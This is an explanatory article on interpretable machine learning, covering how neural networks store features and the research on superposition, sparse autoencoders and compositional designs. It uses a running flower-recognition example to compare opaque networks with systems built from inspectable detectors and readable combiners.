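# Externalised, compositional features in machine learning: decisions built from learned parts that can be inspected

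## How a neural network stores what it has learned

Externalised, compositional features are learned parts of a machine-learning system that people can read, test and replace one at a time, and that the system combines visibly to reach its decisions. Most systems in use today, such as image classifiers and language models, instead store what they have learned in a very long list of numbers, and nobody can look through the list and find the entries for petals or tax law. Engineers do not write those numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

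### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, which for a photo is the brightness of every pixel. Each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. After training, the weights stay the same from photo to photo, so they store what the network has learned. The activations change with every photo and hold what the network has computed about it.

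Training sets the network's weights, starting from random values. It runs examples with known answers through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A large network goes through this cycle a great many times. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, did much to spread the method. It dealt with hidden units, the ones between input and output. One of its examples is the "exclusive or" problem, in which the output should be 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No weighted sum of the two inputs gives that answer. With a hidden unit that equals 1 only when both inputs do, the correct output is the first input plus the second,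 minus twice the hidden unit. Training can find weights that produce such a unit without anyone specifying it.

That hidden unit computes a feature, a property of the input that a system computes and uses. "Both inputs are on" is a very small feature, and "has petals" is a larger one. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they admitted it is slightly circular. The second rules out useful discoveries. A network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and it would be odd not to call that a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska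 and Gavves (2024) prefer to define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors.

### Two ways to recognise a flower

Suppose a system has to decide whether a photo shows a flower.

The first candidate is an ordinary network trained on many photos labelled "flower" or "not a flower". It classifies them well, and it responds to petals because they are good evidence of a flower, but it has no single unit for petals. A photo of a daisy raises the activations of a few hundred units by various amounts, and many of the same units also react to dogs' ears or car wheels. Changing one of the weights involved will therefore disturb the response to petals, ears and wheels together.

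The second candidate has three parts. A petal detector, which is a small trained model, scores how strongly the photo shows petals. A disk detector does the same for the round centre of a daisy or a sunflower. The third part is a one-sentence rule written by a person: if the photo shows petals and a disk, it shows a flower. Both detectors still have to learn from photos, since nobody can define a petal in pixel values, but each has only one job and one output.

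If both systems label a photo of a paper pinwheel "flower", the mistake is easy to trace in the second system. Its petal detector gave the paper blades a high score, and its disk detector gave the pin in the middle a high score, so an engineer can retrain the petal detector on pinwheels and leave everything else unchanged. The second system could also miss a tulip seen from the side, because its rule requires a disk and the tulip's centre is hidden. In that case the detectors are right, and the engineer would need to rewrite the sentence that states the rule. The ordinary network's only record of its decision is a few thousand activations. The engineer can add pinwheels to its training photos and train it again, which may well fix the error but may also remove other behaviour that nobody was monitoring.

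### Many features in few units

The difference between the two systems is an old one in the study of neural networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the most straightforward scheme, local representation, which uses one computing unit for each thing the network has to represent. This scheme is easy to understand because the structure of the hardware matches the structure of the knowledge, and the paper notes that many people assume it is the best scheme for that reason. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

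A pattern of this kind can be described geometrically. The activations of a layer with two units are a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Those of a layer with a thousand units are a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. In many networks, a feature seems to correspond to a direction in that space, and the point moves further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from systems that turn words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

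These directions need not line up with single units. When they do not, a unit responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, and researchers call it polysemantic. This does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. Suppose one unit holds the strength of the petals plus the strength of the disk, and another holds petals minus disk. If the petals are at 3 and the disk is at 1, the two units read 4 and 2. Both units are polysemantic, yet half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, so both original strengths can be recovered. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this case as a mere rotation in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The two directions are still at right angles, so measuring along them instead of along the units separates the features cleanly.

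When a layer holds more features than it has units, their directions can no longer all be at right angles. They overlap, so reading one feature picks up some of the others. This arrangement is called superposition, provided that some method can still read the features back with reasonable accuracy. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features in two dimensions. We can call the features petal, ear and wheel, and give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for petal, (−0.5, 0.87) for ear and (−0.5, −0.87) for wheel. The network stores a photo by multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results. It reads a feature back by multiplying the two stored numbers by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products, and applying a ReLU.

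| The photo shows | Stored numbers | Petal, ear, wheel before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals only | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| An ear only | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Petals and an ear | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None of them | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are present, each is read at half its strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the network represents the photo exactly as it would one with none of them, so no method of reading could tell the two photos apart.

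This scheme works well only if the features rarely appear together. If each appears in half of all photos, independently of the others, then two or more appear together in half of all photos and the scheme works poorly. If each appears in one photo in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about three photos in ten thousand, so the layer gains a third feature with almost no drawback. Most properties of the world are rare enough for this to work, since few photos contain a wheel and even fewer contain a particular breed of dog.

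Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

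Researchers disagree about how much superposition occurs in large trained networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues see ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Cammarata argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. He says superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, an early image network. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with size and training data unchanged, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary, and the figure depends on what counts as a single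 function.

Such judgements need care because people find themes easily. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the inputs that most activated a random direction looked coherent about as often as those that most activated a real neuron. A stricter test is to predict a neuron's behaviour from its description. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons. The descriptions were enough to tell text that makes a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

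But legible neurons would not make "petal" a local feature again. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires altering many neurons, most of which stand for something related to the fact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count ranged from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. No one could read a decision from that many neurons the way one reads the flower rule, even if each neuron had a clear label.

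### Looking for features after training

Many researchers leave the network as it is and try to recover its features after training. The simpler tool for this is the probe. To look for petals, a researcher collects photos with and without them, records the activations in some layer for each photo, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that predicts the label. If the prediction works on new photos, the layer carries information about petals. The network may not use that information, however, since probes can recover many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers switched off a neuron that detected French text. The loss on French rose by 8 per cent in a language model with 70 million weights, but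 by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. If a single unit holds "petal minus wheel" and both features are rare, a ReLU recovers each of them almost perfectly, while the best weighted sum accounts for just half of the variation in either.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance which properties to look for. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It first turns the activations *h* of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, *z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list, as *Dz* + *c*. Training adjusts *U*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the rebuilt activations close to the real ones, with a penalty or a limit that keeps nearly all of *z* at zero for any given input. Each entry of *z* has its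 own direction, a column of *D*, and a person or a language model looks at the inputs that switch the entry on and proposes a name. If the network stored petal, ear and wheel in two units, an autoencoder with three or more entries might separate them. Researchers have built autoencoders with 16 million entries for GPT-4. The entries are estimates. One feature may split into several, a general entry may stay off for some inputs it should respond to because a more specific entry switches on instead, and two training runs can produce different lists. Good test scores are weak evidence that the entries are right, because autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

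Probes and autoencoders are applied after a network has been trained, and they don't change how it computes. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish them from an older line of research that builds systems to be interpretable from the start. Its early products were small decision trees and linear models, in which a person can follow every step. Such models work best when the inputs already mean something, like a patient's age or blood pressure. A single pixel means very little, so a system that recognises flowers has to learn what a petal is. Can it learn such features from data and still store them where people can inspect them?

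## What makes a feature external

A feature is external when people can read, test and replace it on its own and the system computes its decisions from it. The flower system with two detectors qualifies. An engineer can read any photo's petal score next to the description "shows petals", and can test the petal detector alone by counting its errors on a few hundred labelled photos. The rule receives only the two scores, so two photos with the same scores always get the same answer. If *x* is the photo, *p* the petal detector, *d* the disk detector and *g* the rule, the answer is *g*(*p*(*x*), *d*(*x*)). Replacing the petal detector changes only *p*. An ordinary network is also a chain of functions, one for each layer, but no single function in the chain represents petals.

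### Explicit, implicit and tacit information

Philosophers of mind have long made a similar distinction. Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation", from the early 1980s, distinguished three ways a system can hold information, which Spitzer (2016) explains with simple cases in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. Information is explicit if the system stores a physical object that carries it, such as a sentence in a file, and can interpret and use that object. It is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" holds "Eeyore has ears" implicitly, even if it has never derived it. Information is tacit if it lies in the way the system works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which contains no written rule of arithmetic but gives 4 for 2 + 2 because engineers designed its circuits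 to produce results that conform to the rules.

A calculator could instead look up its answers in a table, whose entries Spitzer notes would be explicit. The two calculators might give identical answers. But if both gave 54 for 7 × 8, a technician could correct one entry in the table, whereas the circuits have no part that handles only 7 × 8. A trained network resembles the circuits. Machine-learning researchers usually call its knowledge of petals implicit, but in Dennett's terms it is tacit.

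Dennett also told a story about chess, which *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) examines. A programmer remarked that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet no part of the program stated that aim. Cummins shows how this can happen. Suppose the program considers its pieces from least to most valuable, moving on only when it finds no acceptable move, and its measure of a good move, designed for later in the game, rewards aggression. Lesser pieces have few aggressive moves early on, so the program keeps reaching the queen. A programmer could read every line and still find no instruction to delete, because readable parts can together produce a habit that is not written in any of them.

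Cummins also separates representing a rule from executing it. A running chess program executes its instructions but cannot consult them, because only the interpreter, the separate program that executes them, reads them as text. Externality depends instead on what an engineer can read, and the flower rule is external because the engineer reads the same sentence that the computer executes. If somebody built the rule into a chip and threw the sentence away, the answers would stay the same, but the rule would become tacit.

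In his 1990 essay "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?", the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that information is more explicit the less computation its user needs to extract it. The pixels of a daisy photo contain the information that it shows petals, but extracting it takes millions of multiplications, while a petal score of 0.9 provides it at once. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also treats explicitness as a matter of degree, but still places a requirement on the structure of what the system stores. Kirsh's measure helps explain why activations can be explicit for a network, whose next layer uses a thousand of them in a single step, but useless to a person. External features are judged by how easily a person can extract the information.

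### Five conditions

Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B, gives a more exact definition in its 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The paper defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. It calls a model "inherently interpretable" if its training procedure produces models that satisfy five conditions: nativeness, agreement, validity, interpretation and coverage. The conditions apply to a chosen kind of attribution (an account of how much each variable contributed to an output) and a chosen set of interventions.

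The conditions are easiest to follow if the flower system uses a weighted sum instead of its rule. Each detector gives a score from 0 to 1, and the system answers "flower" when the total, 4 × petals + 3 × disk, is above 5. Neither feature alone can bring the total above 5. The paper pinwheel scores 0.9 for petals and 0.8 for the disk, so its total is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0 and the system wrongly calls it a flower.

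An attribution is native only if its variables are part of the computation that produces the output. The petal score meets this requirement because the total includes it. If a separate program calculated a petal score only to display it beside the answer, that score would not meet the requirement, even if it were accurate.

Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

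|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the output score, Δ̂ℓ is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the largest error allowed. For the pinwheel, the attribution assigns 3.6 to petals, so it predicts that setting the petal score to 0 will lower the total by 3.6. The recomputed total is 2.4, exactly 3.6 lower, so the error is zero, as it always is for a weighted sum.

Other combiners are harder to summarise. If the system multiplied the two scores, the pinwheel would get 0.72, and setting either score to 0 would reduce that to 0. An attribution that credited 0.72 to petals and 0.72 to the disk would correctly predict the effect of removing either score, but it would also predict that removing both lowers the result by 1.44, twice the real change. No pair of credits brings all three errors below 0.24, although anyone who reads the formula can predict every case. The condition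 also excludes methods that measure only the effect of tiny changes. In the weighted sum, setting the pinwheel's petal score to 0 reverses the answer, but lowering it from 0.90 to 0.89 leaves the answer at "flower", so such a method could wrongly suggest that petals are irrelevant.

An intervention is valid only if training has prepared the model for it. Setting the petal score to 0 is valid because many training photos show no petals, but setting it to 50 is invalid because the detector never gives more than 1. The problem is worse when people alter the photo itself. Someone who covers the petals with a black square to see how much they matter may mostly learn how the detectors react to black squares. For text, Guide Labs deals with this by hiding random words throughout training, so the model has already trained on text with missing words.

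Interpretation requires each description to match what its variable encodes. If a detector gives paper blades a score of 0.9, "shows petals" is the wrong description, though "thin shapes spreading from a centre" might fit. Guide Labs warns that a fluent label from a language model is weak evidence, because the model can produce a plausible name even for an incoherent set of examples. A stricter test is whether people who see the examples without the label recognise the same concept.

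Coverage requires the named variables to account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the developers to report the remainder, called the residual. Suppose engineers add a small network that looks at the whole photo and contributes its own number to the total. For a daisy with the same two scores as the pinwheel, it adds 1.5, making the total 7.5. For the pinwheel it subtracts 1.5, so the total falls to 4.5 and the system correctly answers "not a flower". If the sizes of the contributions are added up regardless of sign, the named features supply 80 per cent in both cases. But the residual decides the answer for the pinwheel, and nobody can read the reason. A high coverage figure therefore does not guarantee that the named features settle each decision. Guide Labs also notes that unless training penalises the residual, it may come to supply most of the prediction, which would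 leave the attribution "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Guide Labs groups nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. "Faithfulness" alone usually means causal faithfulness, where the stated reasons correctly predict how the decision changes when someone changes the features. A system can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. Suppose the petal detector learned from garden photos and responds to lawns as well as petals. The attribution still predicts exactly how the total changes when an engineer changes the petal score. But an engineer who relies on the feature's name will wrongly expect a daisy on asphalt to score as high as a daisy on grass. Researchers call the extra information in the petal score "leakage".

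The guarantee is deliberately limited to specified questions about an output, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model. The five conditions concern a feature's value and its effect on the output. They do not require that engineers be able to replace the component that computes the value, so a feature can meet all five and still be only partly external.

### Three degrees of externality

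| Where the feature is | Set its value by hand | Replace its detector alone | Read how its detector works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named layer inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| A store of separate parts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a named layer, every unit has a description and the answer depends on those units, but one large network computes all of them. Steerling-8B has this form. An engineer who notices that a pinwheel gets a high petal value can set that value to 0 for that photo. To fix the error permanently, the engineer has to retrain the shared network, which may also change the disk values.

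When each detector has its own weights and the combiner is separate, an engineer can compare an old and a new petal detector on the same photos and put the old one back if the new one is worse. The engineer still can't read what happens inside each detector.

With code, people can also see how the feature works. A program might count the coloured shapes that touch a central shape and report petals if it finds five or more. A reader can tell before running it that it will mistake the blades of a six-bladed pinwheel for petals, and can edit the line that causes the error. A feature written in ordinary language is only partly open to inspection. If a system stores the question "Does the photo show petals?" and passes it to a language model, anyone can read and reword the question, but an opaque network still decides what counts as a petal.

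### Hard cases

A linear probe for petals is easy to read and test, but it fails nativeness because the network does not use its output. Engineers can build a new system that does use it. They fit one probe for petals and one for disks to the same network, discard the network's own answer, and pass the two probe scores to the flower rule. The probes are the same as before, so externality depends on a feature's place in a system as well as on how legible it is.

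Researchers can bring a sparse autoencoder into the computation in a similar way by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If they add back the reconstruction error so that the network works as it did before, that error is a residual. Showing that the names given to the autoencoder's entries are accurate is harder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests can show this.

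An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features that produced them. One experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 entries, one for each feature. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

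Korznikov and colleagues next compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B, with versions whose training they had restricted. The mildest restriction kept each entry's direction within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. These autoencoders accounted for 79 per cent of the variation, against 85 per cent after full training. Descriptions of their entries were 87 per cent accurate in predicting which texts would switch them on, against 90 per cent after full training. In a test of editing facts, the researchers moved values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the full version 0.72. Autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed at their random starting points did worse, accounting for about 58 per cent of the variation and scoring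 about 0.6 on editing.

These results show that an entry can be useful for editing a model, and have a description that predicts its behaviour fairly well, without matching a feature that the network uses. They do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because a limit of 37 degrees leaves room for real learning. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement on autoencoders.

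Guide Labs counts a chain of thought, the readable text that a language model writes before its answer, as a failure of agreement, because nothing in training ties the text to the computation that produces the answer. The failure is only partial, because a language model takes in its own earlier words as it writes later ones, which makes the text part of the computation. But the answer can also depend directly on the original input. Suppose a model is given a photo, writes that it shows petals and a disk, and concludes that it shows a flower. An engineer can change "a disk" to "no disk" and let the model finish. If the answer is still "flower", the sentence about the disk was not the reason. If the answer changes, the sentence had some effect, but the photo may have had more. A second model that received only the text would have to compute its answer from the text, though it could still respond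 to the wording in ways that no reader would expect.

A retrieval memory is a store of documents or examples that a system can search. People can read, add and delete its entries, but the effect of a change depends on how the system uses them. Steerling-8B can list the training texts that are closest to its answer in its own representation. Guide Labs describes this as similarity, not causation, and deleting a text from the index would not change the answer. Other systems label a photo by a vote among the five most similar stored photos. These entries are external, because deleting one can change the label and anyone can work out how by recounting the votes. The judgement of similarity is not external, because a network makes it, and a stored photo of a daisy does not show whether the petals, colour or background made it the closest match.

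A decision tree over raw pixels has the opposite problem. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pixel in row 14, column 90 is brighter than 0.43, and follows a branch after each one. The tests are the computation, anyone can predict what will happen if a pixel changes, and there is no residual. Even "this pixel is brighter than 0.43" accurately describes its variable, so on a literal reading the tree can satisfy all five conditions. But Guide Labs separately defines a concept as a unit of meaning that people recognise, which excludes the tree. If the tree classifies flowers well, its information about petals is in the pattern of many hundreds of thresholds, and is as tacit as the chess program's habit of bringing out its queen.

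### The regress objection

The most basic objection to external features is that they only move the opacity down a level. For the flower system, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can inspect a decision only if they can inspect everything from which the system computes it.
2. The flower system computes its decision from a petal score and a disk score.
3. A trained network computes each score, and nobody can read its weights any better than those of an ordinary network.
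4. Therefore people cannot inspect the decision.

Dividing the detectors further does not seem to help. Engineers could compute petals from edges, curves and patches of colour, but each of those would need its own detector. The division ends either in networks that nobody can read or, as in the decision tree, in pixels that mean nothing by themselves.

Defenders of external features can argue that people need not inspect everything. An engineer often needs to know only what a component does in order to correct it. People rely on calculators without reading the circuits, because they can check the sums. The petal detector has one job and one output, so an engineer can check it against labelled photos and replace it alone if it fails. These tests also give some assurance about the whole system. If the petal detector is wrong on 3 per cent of the test photos and the disk detector on 4 per cent,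 both are right on at least 93 per cent, however their errors overlap.

This reply works well for petals, but it relies on tests, which cover only the photos that somebody collected. If every petal photo in the collection also shows a lawn and no other photo does, a lawn detector will pass as a petal detector. The assurance also weakens as the number of parts grows. With a thousand detectors that are each wrong on 0.1 per cent of photos, the same calculation no longer guarantees that all of them are right on even one photo.

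Keeping a detector small is a harder problem. A petal detector can be small because petals look much alike. A detector for "this contract term is unfair" also has one task and one output, but it needs a lot of knowledge about law, commerce and people's circumstances, so it may have to be nearly as large as the opaque network the engineers wanted to avoid. The rule "if a term is unfair, flag it" is easy to read, but almost all of the decision happens inside the detector.

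## What makes a decision compositional

For a decision to be readable, both the detectors and the combiner, the component that turns feature values into a decision, have to be open to inspection. If a system computed accurate scores for petals and disks but then passed them to a large opaque network, nobody could tell how the scores led to the answer.

A decision is compositional if the system computes it only from its parts and the way they are put together. In arithmetic, for example, the value of 2 + 3 × 4 depends only on the numbers, the operations and their order. Replacing the 3 with 6 ÷ 2 leaves the result at 14, because the new part has the same value. Putting brackets around 2 + 3 changes the result to 20, although the numbers are the same. Linguists apply the same principle to sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things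 because their structure differs.

Building a decision from the feature scores and "from nothing else" limits which inputs the system can tell apart. Suppose the flower system has a third detector, for leaves, and two photos each score 0.9 for petals, 0.2 for the disk and 0.8 for leaves. One shows a tulip from the side, and the other shows loose rose petals on a pile of leaves. A combiner that receives only the three scores must give both photos the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them whatever its weights. To fix this, the engineer has to add a feature that differs between the photos, such as "has a stem".

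Researchers also call a model's behaviour "compositional" when the model can handle new combinations of familiar things. A large network may correctly describe a purple banana without having trained on one. That success does not show that the network has separate parts for "purple" and "banana".

### Boxes and wires

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a compositional model using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes join together. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The definition starts from a string diagram, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the values that pass between them. In the diagram of the flower system, the photo's wire splits to enter three boxes, one for each detector. The petal, disk and leaf wires run from those boxes into a fourth box, the combiner, and a last wire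 carries the answer.

The drawing fixes the structure but leaves open what each box does. A compositional model therefore also assigns a mathematical object to every wire and box. The petal wire might get the numbers from 0 to 1, and the petal box a particular trained network. This assignment has to respect the joins. If box *g* follows box *f*, and ⟦*f*⟧ is the function assigned to *f*, then

⟦*g* after *f*⟧ = ⟦*g*⟧ after ⟦*f*⟧

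Joining the two boxes has exactly the same effect as running the first function and then running the second on its result.

People enter the definition through the interpretation, which links wires and boxes to terms that a person understands. It can name a wire, for example "brightness", and give meanings to the values on it, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. To understand a value, the reader needs to know which wire it is on, since 0.5 might be a brightness on one and a size on another. When every wire and box has an interpretation, Tull and colleagues call the model compositionally interpretable. Their examples include linear models, decision trees and causal models.

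An engineer can use such a diagram to answer some questions before running the system. If no path leads from the leaf wire to a box, the leaf score cannot affect that box's output. A typical network has no missing paths to reason from, because each unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The engineer can also replace one box, such as the petal detector, with another, which Tull and colleagues call diagram surgery.

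### Why stacked layers are not enough

By this definition every neural network is compositional, because each layer can serve as a box. Tull and colleagues accept this. Anyone can draw a network as a huge string diagram, down to individual neurons, but the diagram explains little if its boxes have no meaning.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that layers are the right parts to divide a network into. Engineers choose how many layers a network has, and a network with fewer or more layers can often do the same computation. Researchers have also found mechanisms that span several layers in language models.

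For example, a network that stores the sum and difference of the petal and disk scores can always give the same answers as one that stores the two scores separately. Both networks are chains of layers, but only the second has a part for petals. Gauderis and colleagues warn that researchers who start from badly chosen parts can describe every part correctly and still fail to explain the whole.

Ordinary networks present a further obstacle. Which sums the ReLU sets to zero depends on the photo, so researchers cannot simply multiply the weights of neighbouring layers to find out what the layers do together. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, removed this obstacle with a different kind of network, the χ-net (pronounced "kai-net"). Each layer takes a list of numbers *h* that includes a constant 1, forms two sets of weighted sums, and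 multiplies them entry by entry:

new *h* = (*Ah*) × (*Bh*)

Every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. If a row of *A* selects petals and the same row of *B* selects the disk, the output is petal × disk. If the row of *B* selects the constant 1 instead, the output is the petal score unchanged. Stacking such layers produces products of products, so researchers can expand the whole network, except the last step that turns scores into probabilities, into a single polynomial. With three layers, each term multiplies at most eight inputs. Researchers can study this polynomial from the weights, without running the network on any photos. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) had already used layers of this type in shallow image classifiers and small language models, with a decomposition exactly equivalent to the original computation.

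Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer χ-net to recognise digits in photos of house numbers, and ranked the directions in each layer's activations by their importance to the whole network. They could remove about 70 per cent of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90 per cent with a small loss. The four connections between the network's stages each used the equivalent of 83 to 229 dimensions when measured by a standard method that examines each layer separately, but only 2 to 13 when measured by the whole-network method. This supports the argument against treating layers as the natural parts, although the evidence comes from one small network and the same two lead authors.

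The parts that emerged are only partly readable. Some of the input patterns look like edges or rough digits. In the first two layers, products with the constant 1 make up about 90 per cent of the interactions by size, so these layers mostly add patterns together. The last layer mixes them in more complicated ways. In one example, the network correctly recognised a 3 that looked rather like a 9. The largest positive contribution went to 9, and 3 scored slightly higher only because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9. Few people would accept a list of such contributions as a reason for the decision, even though each number is exact.

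In Dooms and colleagues' own comparison, χ-nets with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, although the researchers describe χ-nets as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks. They also expect deeper χ-nets to be harder to interpret, because more interactions will run through several layers. On their project page, CompInterp (2025), they reported that they were extending the approach to larger kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models.

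### A notation for comparing designs

A χ-net has exact joins but unnamed parts. Designers of other models start with named features and then choose a combiner. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) divides these models into three stages. A backbone, usually a large network, turns the input into activations. A concept encoding map turns the activations into named features, and a concept composition map (the combiner) turns the features into an answer. Some encoding maps compare the input with stored examples and others are trained on labelled features, but the combiner receives a list of scores either way.

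Barbiero's paper, published in August 2026, adapts a notation from physics so that engineers can compare these stages. A circle stands for an array of numbers, and each line attached to it stands for one dimension of the array. Connecting two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. A line left open becomes a dimension of the result. An engineer draws a weighted sum by connecting a circle of features to a circle of weights. Each drawing translates directly into a few lines of code.

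The notation makes it easier to see which features a design mixes. If a long formula treats each feature separately, a reader has to work through its subscripts to find that out, while in a drawing the features' line visibly stays separate until the final sum. Barbiero also drew Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model, in a diagram that corresponds to about 30 lines of code. The diagram includes a direct path from the first input to the output, so a reader can see that the named concepts are not the only route. The notation is exact for multiplication and addition, but steps such as a ReLU or a rule's threshold need extra symbols, and diagrams of complete large models become unwieldy.

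### One photo, three combiners

The photo of the tulip scored 0.9 for petals, 0.2 for the disk and 0.8 for leaves. Three simple combiners treat these scores differently.

| Combiner | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 − 2.5 = 0.5, a probability of about 0.62 | Flower |
| Rule: petal and disk both above 0.5 | 0.9 passes, 0.2 fails | Not a flower |
| Part-whole tree | Flower head: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Whole flower: 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.30, below the required 0.5 | Not a flower |

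Only the weighted sum is right about the tulip. For the rose petals, which have the same scores, only the weighted sum is wrong.

### Weighted sums and additive models

Barbiero finds that the combiner in most interpretable designs is a simple linear model. Here its formula is

score = 2 × petal + 2 × disk + leaf − 2.5

The system turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) and outputs "flower" when the probability is above one half, that is, when the score is above 0.

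The reason is a list of contributions: 1.8 from petals, 0.4 from the disk, 0.8 from leaves and −2.5 from the constant. Without the leaves, the total would be −0.3 and the answer would be "not a flower". Without the disk, it would be 0.1 and the answer would stay the same. The answer therefore depended on the leaves, although they contributed less than half as much as the petals. An engineer might well object to that and lower the weight on leaves.

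The contributions add up in the score but not in the probability. Removing the disk's 0.4 lowers the tulip's probability from 0.62 to 0.52. For a photo with the highest possible score, 2.5, removing the same 0.4 lowers the probability only from 0.92 to 0.89.

A weighted sum also assumes that each feature matters in proportion to its score. A few leaves are good evidence of a flower, but a photo full of leaves is more likely to show a hedge. A generalised additive model can represent this by giving each feature its own curve:

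score = *b* + *s*₁(petal) + *s*₂(disk) + *s*₃(leaf)

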